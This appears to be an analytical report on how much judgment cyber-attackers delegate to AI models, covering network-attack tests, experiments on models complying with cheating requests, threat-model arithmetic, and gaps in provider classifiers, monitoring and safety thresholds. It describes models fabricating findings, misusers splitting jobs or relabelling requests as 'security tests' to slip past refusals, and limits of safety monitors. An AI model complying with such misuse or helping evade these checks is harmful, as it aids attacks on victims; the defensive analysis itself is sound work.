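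OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

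A model that succeeds in all 12 of its runs may still fail sometimes. If its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time, assuming the runs were independent. A much lower rate would be hard to reconcile with the result.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Someone using the public version against a defended company would face obstacles that this test left out.

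The institute chose the network and the goal, and the models decided how to reach that goal. This design fixed the models' delegation share at 0% for strategic decisions and 100% for tactical and technical ones, so the 100% can't be used to estimate how much criminals delegate. The test does show that these models can make the tactical decisions in a network attack well enough to succeed, so an operator could leave those decisions to them.

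This could still affect what operators choose to delegate. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the operators had to check Claude's results partly because it overstated findings and made some up. A more reliable model would give a similar group less reason to review each step. But the group may also have had reasons for its approval points that a better model wouldn't remove, such as avoiding detection or keeping superiors in control.

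The lack of defenders made the test easier and also limited what it could show about judgment. A good intruder has to decide when to wait, which machines to leave alone, and when a promising route is too noisy. The test didn't measure this part of tactical judgment, because a reckless choice has no consequences on a network that nobody is watching. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

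A range could test some strategic decisions if the institute gave the model several simulated companies and an aim such as "make money", then recorded which company it chose and how. OpenAI already defines its highest level of cyber risk partly by what a model can do "given only a high level desired goal". The results would show how the model chooses when an operator lets it, but not how often operators do so.

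### Rules, goals and dishonesty

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) studied what people ask for when they hand a task to a machine. In the first study, 597 people privately watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reporting would earn 35 cents on average, and always reporting a six would earn 60 cents.

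Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

| Who reported | What the participant specified | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each number reported | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | What to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | One of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
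| A machine given a goal | A setting between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The researchers' explanation is that people want to profit from cheating without seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if the roll is a one, report a six" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the machine. The results held when the researchers relabelled the two ends of the dial to mention only profit, so the original wording probably didn't cause them.

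Vagueness doesn't explain all of the dishonesty, however. People who wrote rules stated their lies in full, yet they were less likely to be honest than people who reported for themselves, which the researchers hadn't expected. Having a machine deliver a lie may make lying easier, even for someone who has specified the lie exactly.

The second study had 801 participants, and those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. Honesty rates were similar among those who did. About half delegated, whichever kind of instruction the machine accepted, although the researchers had predicted that more people would delegate when the machine took vaguer instructions. Vague instructions affected what people asked for more than whether they delegated.

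Misusers usually write to models in ordinary language, and the third study tested instructions written that way. By their own account, participants asked for some cheating in about 25% of these instructions, roughly the same as with explicit rules and far below the dial's 85% or so. The dial's 15% honesty rate therefore shouldn't be applied to prompts. People can write vague prompts, but a text box doesn't encourage vagueness the way a dial does.

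The participants didn't clearly ask for more cheating from machines than from human assistants, but the machines complied more often. When people asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. In a fourth study, about evading a tax that went to the Red Cross, the models complied with about 60% of such requests. Human assistants complied with only about 25% to 40% across the two tasks, although refusing cost them money. Warnings reduced the models' compliance, and the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting, placed after the user's instructions. Developers have since replaced all four models, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Still, an operator who uses a compliant model loses the check that a human accomplice might refuse.

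The experiments suggest that analysts should be careful when interpreting instructions such as "get as much as you can from this company". Such an order leaves the method to the model, so the choice of method scores 1, but the operator may still have cared which method the model used. The operator may have wanted threats against patients or staff and preferred not to say so. The delegation share records that the model made the choice, and an investigator assessing blame would also need to ask what the operator expected it to choose.

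The experiments can't show how often criminals do this, because the participants were ordinary people who stood to gain about 25 cents from lying on every roll. An extortionist who has already decided to threaten a hospital may have little self-image left to protect, and may prefer exact instructions because mistakes could have serious consequences. But a criminal might also use vague instructions to have a defense in court, a motive that participants in a harmless game didn't have. An extortionist who would never name a children's hospital as a target might also accept one from a model told to find "whoever will pay", but no experiment has tested this.

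### A four-arm trial that separates technique from decisions

A trial could measure the two kinds of help separately by comparing four groups that receive both kinds, only the first, only the second, or neither. It would need a harmless task that involves real strategic, tactical and technical decisions.

One suitable experiment is a collecting game in which each participant has four hours to gather items from 40 fictional museum archives. Participants choose one of ten themes, which determines what every item is worth, then decide which archives to search and when to give up on one and try another. The files are in awkward formats, so searching them takes some programming. The researchers assign participants to groups at random and pay them for the points they score.

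| Arm | Who writes the code | Who chooses the theme, archives and timing | Average score (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Person | Person | 20 |
| Technical help only | Model | Person | 35 |
| Decisions only | Person | Model | 26 |
| Both | Model | Model | 56 |

An ordinary uplift trial would compare the first and last arms and find a gain of 36 points, with no way to tell where it came from. The other two arms make it possible to break the gain down:

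effect of technical help alone = 35 − 20 = 15

effect of decisions alone = 26 − 20 = 6

interaction = (56 − 35) − (26 − 20) = 15

The interaction is the gain from having both kinds of help, beyond the sum of their separate gains. In this example, the model's decisions are worth 6 points to people who write their own code and 21 to people whose code the model writes, so the interaction is 15. That would make sense if knowing the best archive is of little use to someone who can't open its files. If the score in the last arm were 38, the interaction would be −3, and each kind of help would partly replace the other.

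The interaction is harder to measure than the separate effects because it combines the random errors of four averages instead of two. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the researchers would need about 28 people in each of two arms to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point effect of technical help. For a 15-point interaction, they would need about 56 in each of the four arms, or 224 in all. An interaction half that size would take four times as many. The researchers should also run a pilot, because a task can turn out much harder than expected, as it did in Hong and colleagues' trial.

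The hardest part would be keeping the two kinds of help separate. If a participant in the technical arm asks for a script that finds "the best items", the model has to decide what "best" means. The researchers could instruct the model to ask for a definition instead, then have coders check the transcripts for decisions the model made anyway. In the decisions-only arm, the model would have to name an archive without explaining how to read its files.

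In this design, participants in the two decision arms have to follow the model's choices, so the comparisons measure how useful the model's judgment is, not how readily people accept it. A further experiment could measure acceptance by randomly varying the model's recommendation and letting participants choose freely. Suppose two archives are equally promising, and the model recommends archive A to a random half of the participants and archive B to the rest. If 80% choose A when the model recommends it, and 30% choose A when it recommends B, the recommendation determined the choice for about 50% of people, assuming nobody deliberately does the opposite of what the model recommends. Analysts can rarely run this test on a real crime.

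The 50% figure wouldn't carry over to criminals, who have more to lose than points in a game. Differences between groups might carry over better. If novices followed the recommendation far more often than experienced programmers, an analyst would have some reason to expect the same difference between inexperienced and experienced intruders, and could check for it in misuse logs.

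## What the estimate changes in a threat model

In AI risk research, a threat model describes how a capability could lead to harm, and sometimes puts numbers on the harm. A simple quantitative version multiplies four terms:

expected harm per year = able operators × attempts per operator × chance of success × harm per success

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used these terms to build nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks for the research organisation SaferAI. A shorter account of the work, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, explains that the first two terms are separate because AI might bring in new attackers or lead existing ones to attack more often.

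The delegation share helps explain why the four terms change and which of them could change further. It isn't a fifth term, because an estimate of harm with AI already includes the effects of the model's decisions, and multiplying by the share would count them twice.

### How each kind of help moves the four terms

Skill uplift adds attackers who knew what they wanted to do but lacked the skill to do it, while delegated judgment adds people who wouldn't have known whom to attack or how much to demand. Some barriers remain in both cases. Experts in Murray and colleagues' study pointed out that the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang isn't technical. The LockBit gang asked prospective partners for a one-bitcoin deposit, and a threat to leak data is more credible from a well-known gang.

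Technical help increases the number of attempts each operator can make by shortening the work, while delegation does so by reducing how often a person has to read something and decide.

Technical help usually raises a misuser's chance of success, but delegating judgment can raise or lower it. Letting a model choose the route through a network may improve a novice's chances and reduce an experienced spy's.

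Harm per success depends heavily on judgment, as two computer worms from 2017 show. Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that modest code changes could have raised the cost to around $100 billion in the worst case. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. How far to let a worm spread is a strategic decision, and in these cases wider spread could have multiplied the damage by ten or more.

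The two kinds of help overlap when an intruder gets stuck, asks a model what to try, and receives a working command. The answer supplies both know-how and the next move, and both affect the chance of success. An analyst can avoid double counting by estimating the terms first for technical help alone and then for technical help plus delegation, as in this invented example.

| | No AI | Technical help only | Technical help and delegated decisions |
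|---|---|---|---|
| Able operators | 100 | 130 | 150 |
| Attempts per operator per year | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 6% |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $4.0 million | $12.5 million | $40.5 million |

In the last column, the model chooses somewhat badly, so attempts fail more often and bring in less when they succeed. Total harm is still more than three times as high as with technical help alone, because each operator makes five times as many attempts. Delegation would increase harm if each operator made more than about nine attempts a year. The result therefore depends mostly on whether delegation frees operators to make that many more attempts.

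### How many runs one person can supervise

If an operation waits for a person at each approval point, that person's attention limits how many attacks can proceed at once. A rough ceiling is the time the model works on each run divided by the time the person spends on it:

parallel runs ≤ model time ÷ human time

The times Anthropic reported for two stages of the 2025 espionage campaign, exploiting a flaw and extracting a database, give these ceilings (times in minutes):

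| Stage | Shortest run, longest review | Longest run, shortest review | Short with short, long with long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 60 ÷ 10 = 6 | 240 ÷ 2 = 120 | 24 to 30 |
| Data | 120 ÷ 20 = 6 | 360 ÷ 5 = 72 | 18 to 24 |

One person could therefore supervise at most 6 to 120 runs at the exploitation stage and 6 to 72 at the data stage. The last column, which pairs long runs with long reviews, is more plausible. It also fits Anthropic's September 2026 observation that individual operators handled dozens of victims in parallel, although that observation doesn't include how often they had to approve anything.

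The calculation assumes that the operator does nothing but review, switches between victims instantly, never has two runs waiting at once, and has unlimited computing power. An operator who works eight hours a day while the models could run for 24 can keep only about a third as many runs busy on average.

Checking for false results lowers the ceiling further. Suppose a two-hour run needs five minutes of review, which allows 24 runs in parallel. If the model also reports three findings that each take five minutes to verify, the human time rises to 20 minutes per run and the ceiling drops to six. If half of those runs rest on findings the model exaggerated or invented, only three are useful. The espionage group's real ceiling may have been lower for this reason. A more reliable model would raise the ceiling without changing who makes the decisions.

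However, human attention at the approval points probably didn't limit the espionage campaign to about 30 targets. One pass through both stages would have taken 7 to 30 minutes of human time per target, or 3.5 to 15 hours for all of them. One person could have done that in two long working days. Each target may have needed several passes, but many of the attacks probably failed early. The group's interest in those targets, or the work of building the framework, seems a more likely limit.

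Miscounting approvals can distort this kind of estimate. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated network defence, describes the campaign as an attack on about thirty targets with people involved at only four to six decision points. Anthropic's figure may have been for each target. At ten minutes per decision, four to six decisions in total would take at most an hour of human attention, while four to six per target could take up to about 30 hours.

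### What limits an operator who removes the approval points

An operator who removes the approval points still can't make unlimited attempts. The number is at most the smaller of two limits:

attempts ≤ min(operator's time ÷ time per attempt, computing budget ÷ cost per attempt)

Suppose an operator has 40 hours a week and each attempt needs 30 minutes of attention for approvals, which allows 80 attempts. The operator also has $10,000 a week for computing, enough for 200 attempts at $50 each, which is roughly what the fastest run on the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test network cost. Removing the approvals raises the number of attempts from 80 to 200, where the budget becomes the limit. With a budget of $4,000, the number would stay at 80. Attacks on real, defended companies could well cost more per attempt.

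The operator then has to decide how to divide the computing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that models did better on a simulated company network when they could use more tokens, the small units of text they process. Raising the allowance from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved performance by as much as 59%, with no sign of levelling off. For the same money, an operator could make ten attempts on different targets with the smaller allowance. If that allowance is enough to finish an attack at all, a criminal who will take any victim should usually prefer the ten attempts, while a spy who needs one particular ministry's files should prefer the single long one.

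Attackers who use a stolen AI key don't pay for the model, so their use is limited by how long the key keeps working and how much the owner's account allows. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, at that victim's expense. Anterola and colleagues treat access as a multiplier on AI-enabled harm. They set it at 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public interface, below 1 for restricted access, and potentially above 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify.

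An operator can replace an approval point with a rule, as whoever ran the exploit_agent framework apparently did, or with the model's judgment. Both have the same effect on the supervision ceiling. But a rule works only for situations its author foresaw, so an operator who attacks many dissimilar networks has to either leave more decisions to the model or make them personally.

Pauses for approval also affect an attack's chance of success, because they give defenders time. Boboila and colleagues cite an average of 29 minutes between an intruder's first access and the move to a second machine, with a fastest observed time of 27 seconds. An agent that waits ten minutes for permission loses much of its speed advantage over a human security team. But a pause may save the attack if it lets the misuser stop the agent from doing something reckless.

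### Mistakes, shared habits and missing accomplices

How delegation affects the chance of success depends on whose judgment the model replaces. Murray and colleagues found the largest gain from the AI of 2025 in phishing by amateurs, and an apparent loss in espionage by the most capable state units. The stated reasons for the loss were that AI tools would create friction and might mislead their users. The evidence for the loss is weak because the estimates came from AI models role-playing as experts, and their unusually narrow uncertainty ranges accounted for part of the drop.

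Models' mistakes may also be more alike than people's. A thousand extortionists choosing victims on their own have different preferences and blind spots, but if they all ask the same model, many may be directed to the same kind of company and given the same first step. The average harm might not change, but it would become harder to predict how much harm occurs.

Suppose 100 attempts in a year each have a 6% chance of success. The expected number of successes is six, whether or not the outcomes are correlated. If the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation is about 2.4. If shared habits give every pair of attempts a correlation of 0.1, it is about 7.8. There would then be more years with few successes, when defenders have learned the model's usual approach, and more years with many, when the approach works nearly everywhere. A threat model that reports only expected harm leaves out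 this difference. Murray and colleagues make a similar point about rare catastrophes, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

There is some evidence that operators repeat methods, but not that large numbers of them choose similar victims. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days found one route that worked and used it on all of them with small adjustments. That criminal and a French-speaking hacktivist both used PentAGI, a publicly available framework for AI-run security testing, or something similar. Using the same software can lead operators to behave similarly even when their models differ.

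Using a model can also mean having fewer accomplices. If an operation needs five people besides its leader, and each has a 10% chance of going to the police, the chance that at least one does is about 41%, compared with 10% for a single accomplice. The 10% figure is invented, but a lower risk of being reported would raise the chance of success and might encourage people who have nobody they trust.

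Most of this effect doesn't require delegated judgment. A model that writes code to order replaces a programmer who might have refused, even if the leader makes every decision. Delegation matters more when it replaces a partner who would have argued about the target or talked the leader out of threatening patients. The check on the leader is probably weaker with a model, as Köbis and colleagues' experiments suggest, but some of it remains because models sometimes refuse and AI companies pass information to the authorities. Replacing five accomplices with a monitored model removes five possible informers but may leave a full transcript of the operator's exchanges with the model.

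### Serious harm without much autonomy

Anthropic's September 2026 publication contains a serious objection to giving delegation a large role in a threat model. It treats autonomy and harm as "separate axes" and reports that a person directed every step in several of the worst compromises it covers. On this view, autonomy makes operations faster, larger and cheaper, but their severity depends on many other factors.

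In the four-term model, autonomy mostly affects attempts per operator, and severity is a separate term, so it would be a mistake to use delegation share as a measure of danger. In the invented example, 150 delegating operators together cause $40.5 million of harm a year. A single theft in which a person typed every command could cost its victims $50 million, but an analyst who ranked operations by delegation share would put it last.

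A person who directs every step may still be following a model's advice, as the 2025 extortionist may have done with ransoms. So although Anthropic's observation shows that serious harm doesn't require an agent working alone, it doesn't show how much of the judgment behind the worst compromises came from people.

The share also helps forecast how harm will grow. Suppose two groups each cause $10 million of harm this year. In the first, experienced intruders choose every victim and every move, so the group can grow only as fast as it finds and trains more of them. The second leaves those choices to a model and can grow by buying or stealing more computing power. A fall in the price of AI would therefore help the second group grow much more than the first.

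Anthropic argues that autonomy lowers an attacker's costs and leaves the payoff largely unchanged, which makes marginal targets worth attacking. Suppose a small company would pay $10,000 and an attack has a 6% chance of success, for an expected return of $600. The attack isn't worthwhile if it takes $1,000 of a skilled person's time, but it is if it takes $100 of computing. The attacker also has to find thousands of such companies and decide how to approach each one, and if a person has to do that work, the cost of their time soon uses up the savings.

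### How published models treat human decisions

Most quantitative models of misuse include little about whether the misuser or the AI makes the decisions. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the cybersecurity frameworks that newer models build on. One widely used framework, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, estimates how often threats occur, how vulnerable the target is, and how large the loss would be. Jackson and colleagues write that such frameworks assume human-driven threats with fairly stable characteristics and don't account for AI systems as autonomous attackers.

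Murray and colleagues went further than most in their nine models, estimating the four terms for each scenario without AI, with the best AI of the time, and with AI that could solve every task in two benchmarks of technical hacking skill. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulating experts, supplied the estimates for the other scenarios.

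No single term drove the increase across the nine models, and attempts per operator was never the largest contributor. That seems to count against the invented example, where it was by far the largest. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would increase the risk of getting caught, that attackers would lack the infrastructure, and that people would have to check the AI's output, which would limit parallel work. The last reason assumes the kind of approval points that some operators have since removed, but the first two could still hold in a fully unattended operation.

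The experts also learned little about judgment from the benchmarks. Several found it hard to infer from a model's hacking scores whether it could negotiate a ransom. Some thought AI might lead to nastier threats, such as threats to harm a hospital's patients, while others expected payments to depend on the victim's size and policies whatever the attacker did. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that AI help with strategy and planning could affect the number of operators and attempts, but leave measuring that help better to future work.

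Anterola and colleagues' model, from July 2026, combines the first two terms into the volume of attacks. In its main calculation, AI raises that volume and, for some kinds of attacker, the chance of success, while harm per success stays fixed. Keeping harm fixed is reasonable when AI gives technical help, but it leaves out AI's effect on harm when it chooses the ransom or the threat. Their more general formula lets harm per success vary, so an analyst could add this effect without rebuilding the model.

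Halstead and Righetti's worm model has separate terms for what attackers are able to do, what they are willing to do, and how much damage would follow. They asked experts and skilled forecasters to imagine that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone for three months, develop the powerful exploits a major worm needs. Under that assumption, the model implied roughly $1–10 billion a year in extra expected damage. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, and they disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release such worms, so the result is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

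Separating willingness from ability prevents the common error of assuming that everyone who could attack will. But the scenario changes only hackers' ability. If someone would release a worm only after a model had picked the target and designed the damage, delegation would also have changed that person's willingness. Uplift trials don't measure this effect. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomised trial of AI's value to lower-skilled attackers, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges. Such a trial can improve the estimate of how many people are able to attack, but its participants don't have to decide whether to commit a crime.

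A threat model that multiplies probabilities for each technique by numbers of actors and attacks is more useful for comparing two versions of the model than for producing dollar totals, which can change tenfold with one uncertain input. Experts could estimate each term once for operators who use AI only for technical work and once for operators who also let it make decisions. Many errors in the baseline would then cancel out, and the answers would show which term the experts expect delegation to change. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* supported asking experts to explain their predictions but argued that this kind of multiplication teaches little about cyber risk, compared with nuclear safety, where modelling is more informative. That criticism is fair for the dollar totals but applies less to the comparison.

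## What the estimate changes in safeguards and incident reports

After a break-in, a company's security staff may give an AI model the list of stolen files and ask which ones matter most, to decide whom to warn first. The intruder can send an identical request. A filter that checks requests for dangerous technical content will let both through, because neither contains any. Blocking both would hinder the security staff, and the intruder could still look for valuable files without the model, for example by opening a folder marked "contracts".

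### Why filters for techniques miss decisions

Anthropic runs separate AI systems, called safety classifiers, alongside Claude Fable 5, and has published lists of what they should and shouldn't block. It wants them to block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or hiding from security software, which help attackers far more than defenders. For now it also wants them to block high-risk dual uses, such as breaking into systems, which professional testers do as well as criminals. The classifiers should let through many low-risk dual uses and all benign ones.

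Nearly everything on the two blocked lists is a technique. The table sorts some of an extortionist's possible requests into the four categories. Anthropic's lists don't mention the requests about files and ransoms, so where the table places those requests is a guess.

| Request | What the extortionist hands over | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program that locks the victim's files | Technical work | Prohibited |
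| Get from this machine to the next one | Technical work and perhaps a tactical decision | High-risk dual use |
| Find companies that run this outdated system | Part of the choice of victim | Low-risk dual use |
| Say which of these files matter most | A tactical decision | Benign, as incident response |
| Estimate what this company could afford to pay | Part of a strategic decision | None; it looks like financial analysis |

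These classifiers are less likely to block a request the more it concerns the aim and terms of the crime. They don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, although Anthropic has separate classifiers for some related topics.

The classifiers may still block some requests about victims by accident. Anthropic deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests as a "safety margin", and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. As a result, the classifiers block a large fraction of low-risk dual uses, including some searches for exposed systems. A margin wide enough to cover ranking files would also block requests from lawyers, auditors and archivists.

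Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) has a similar gap. The rating starts with how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. If it takes them no further, scoring stops at the lowest level. Any criminal can pick a victim unaided, so a jailbreak that only got the model to pick victims might be rated at that level, even if it let each criminal attack five times as many companies. The scale does partly account for judgment, because a jailbreak scores lower if the attacker needs expertise to tell which of the model's outputs work.

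### Requests, sessions and accounts

Misusers can also split a harmful job into harmless-looking steps or spread it across several accounts, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out. Companies therefore also monitor behaviour over longer periods. Each level of monitoring can reveal different things about whether the misuser or the AI is making the decisions.

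| Level | Information available | Delegation it can reveal | Likely false alarm | Cost to security workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A prompt and its answer | A choice the operator openly asks for | A tester's request for an exploit | The task stops at once |
| Session | The order of prompts, answers and tool use | Who first named the victim, and whether the agent waited for approval | An authorised test that looks like an intrusion | A long job may stop halfway, and the company examines more of the work |
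| Account | Many sessions, plus identity and payment details | A habit, such as letting the model pick a new victim each day | A security firm that tests many clients | Identity checks, stored data and the risk of a ban |

Whole sessions are more informative because weak signs combine. Suppose one session in 10,000 belongs to an extortionist. Ranking files by sensitivity is five times as common in extortion sessions as in others, estimating a company's finances is four times as common, and drafting a message with a payment deadline is five times as common. If these signs are independent, all three together are 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 times as common in extortion sessions, so the chance that a session with all three belongs to an extortionist is about 1 in 100, up from 1 in 10,000.

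That would justify a closer look but not a ban, because about 99 in 100 such sessions would still be innocent. If the session also includes copying data out of a company's network, and that is 50 times as common in extortion, the chance of extortion rises to about one in three. These figures are invented, and real signs can occur together in innocent work. A lawyer collecting a debt might well rank documents, check a company's finances and set a deadline, so the true increase would be smaller.

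False alarms add up too, which is a particular problem for request filters. Suppose a filter blocks one in 200 of a defender's harmless requests. If the defender's agent makes 100 such requests during a job, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. A session monitor could wait for more evidence before stopping the job, but the delay would give a real intruder more time.

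Account monitoring can detect an operator who keeps each session innocuous. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that manual review is slow and hard to scale, and that abusive patterns are hard to define without invading users' privacy or flagging legitimate research. Account monitoring also works poorly when a group uses stolen keys or several companies' models.

### What Anthropic changed after its 832-account study

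In June 2026, Guru and colleagues reported that the number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk, and described changes to Anthropic's safeguards. The company had updated its classifiers and expanded its probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity, to catch the techniques most associated with high-risk accounts. It was also developing signals for behaviour that MITRE's catalogue doesn't cover: long chains of steps without human involvement, changes of course directed by the AI, and operations the model runs through connected tools.

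The signal for AI-directed changes of course comes closest to detecting delegated judgment, but it is probably hard to use by itself because agents also change course constantly in legitimate work. A coding agent that hits an error and tries another library is doing the same kind of thing as an agent that finds one server locked and tries the next. The signal would be more useful combined with evidence that the agent is inside somebody else's network.

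On its most capable models, Anthropic had also begun to block individual requests for prohibited activity, such as ransomware development and mass data theft. It sent riskier dual-use work through a verification programme for defenders.

Guru and colleagues give no results for any of these changes, such as how many operations the new signals caught, how many innocent users they flagged, or whether misusers adapted. It would be especially useful to know how far an operation had got when a safeguard stopped it. A monitor that reacts only when data leaves a network may be very accurate, but by then the model may have chosen the victim, the route and the files.

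### What verification costs legitimate security workers

In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes having a request blocked in Claude Code and getting approval for dual-use work a few days after applying to Anthropic's verification programme. The programme has since become more elaborate, and Anthropic's support page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026, updated in October) describes three tiers of access.

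| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking for flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations only | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure | Organisations only | None; each review involves the US government |

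Individuals must show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. Members generally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Individuals can't apply for Red Team access. Anthropic says that even approved users may be wrongly blocked, but the page gives no rate.

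These checks mostly concern who the user is, which is weak evidence of how much the user delegates. However, an in-house team that applies for Red Team access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. In legitimate work, a responsible person has therefore made one strategic decision, the choice of target, before the agent starts. A provider could ask for the list of approved systems and stop any agent that attacks something else.

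That would catch a model choosing victims for an operator who has no authority over them, without restricting the tactical choices that honest testers delegate. It would fail if the authorisation were forged, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that people can fabricate credentials. Testers whose clients change the scope halfway through would also have extra paperwork.

### How safety frameworks word their thresholds

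AI companies also publish frameworks that specify which capabilities require stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the usual cyber thresholds are the ability to give non-experts significant help and the ability to carry out a whole attack without human intervention. These thresholds leave out the intermediate case, in which a person stays involved throughout but lets the model make most of the decisions. The 2025 extortionist may have worked this way.

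OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) partly separates helping an attacker from devising an attack. A model reaches the "High" cyber threshold if it removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating the attacks. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" for attacks given only a high-level goal. The last condition describes a model that can take over tactical decisions and part of the strategy, though a person who sets a goal such as "steal this company's designs" would already have chosen the aim and the victim.

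Help for human attackers is harder to assign to a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the document, objects that the High threshold requires automation, although AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates anything. OpenAI has since said that High also covers models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. On that reading, High includes both help and automation, while Critical covers only models that can act without a person.

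Under the 2025 text, a High model needs safeguards before release, whereas a Critical one needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model. It did not specify whether the concern was finding unknown flaws or devising attacks from a goal, so the announcement alone doesn't show how much judgment Astra could take over. The AI Security Institute's later tests are more informative because the Astra models chose every move after the institute had set the goal.

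OpenAI lists the ability to carry out a long attack "without being directed by a human" separately, as long-range autonomy, which is only a research category and has no threshold of its own. The wording may change, because OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has a single cyber threshold. A model crosses it by providing enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold doesn't distinguish between helping with an attack and making decisions about it, but it may cover both. If criminals attacked more companies because a model chose the victims, expected harm would rise and the model could cross the threshold.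 But a test of technical skill alone would miss that effect, so Google would need to include it in its tests.

Anthropic still has cyber safeguards, but version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, no longer sets a capability threshold that would trigger them. The policy's table covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The Frontier Model Forum's comparison of thresholds as of January still lists a cyber threshold for Anthropic, for models that could "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks. A model could meet that threshold by doing either, so it didn't separate help from automation. The threshold predates the substantial changes Anthropic made to the policy in February, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes.

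Some other thresholds in the Frontier Model Forum's comparison mention decisions more directly. Microsoft's "Medium" level includes a model that partly automates "generic target identification and planning (but not execution)". This ranks help with choosing victims below help with serious attacks, which is reasonable for one operator but less so if thousands use the same model. Meta has a threshold for widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud, a crime that may require little technical skill from the model but many small judgments about what to tell a victim next.

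All these thresholds concern what a model can do or what harm could follow, not how often misusers let it decide.

### What provider safeguards can't prevent

A provider's safeguards don't cover a model that misusers run on their own computers. Google acknowledges that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may let people remove its safeguards. If safeguards push the misusers who delegate the most judgment towards models they run themselves, the provider's figures could show delegation falling while it rises elsewhere.

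A model that refuses to make a decision for a misuser may still supply the technique. Suppose an extortionist asks which of three companies to attack and the model refuses to choose. The extortionist can pick the largest and ask in a new session for help with a "security test" of that company, so the refusal lowers the delegation share without preventing the attack.

In the previous section's invented threat model, operators caused $40.5 million of harm a year when they used AI for both technical help and decisions, and $12.5 million when they used it for technical help alone. A safeguard that stopped all delegation of decisions but no technical help would cut the harm by about 69%, but leave it at about three times the $4 million that operators caused without AI. The reduction would be smaller if operators replaced the model's choices with simple rules, because they could still make many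 attempts.

Blocking techniques while allowing advice has the opposite weakness, because an experienced intruder with working tools may need only the advice. Companies therefore have reason to test their safeguards against both kinds of help. One team of testers could start with a fixed plan and ask the AI for the technical work, while another could start with working tools and ask it to make the decisions.

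### What an incident report should disclose

Readers can't estimate delegation from a report that says only that an attack was "autonomous" or needed little human involvement. A report would need to include:

- the decisions it covers, from the aim to the use of the proceeds
- who proposed each option and who chose, including who wrote any standing instructions
- how long approvals took, and how many proposals the operator changed or refused
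- the kind of record behind each finding, such as provider logs or traces on a victim's systems
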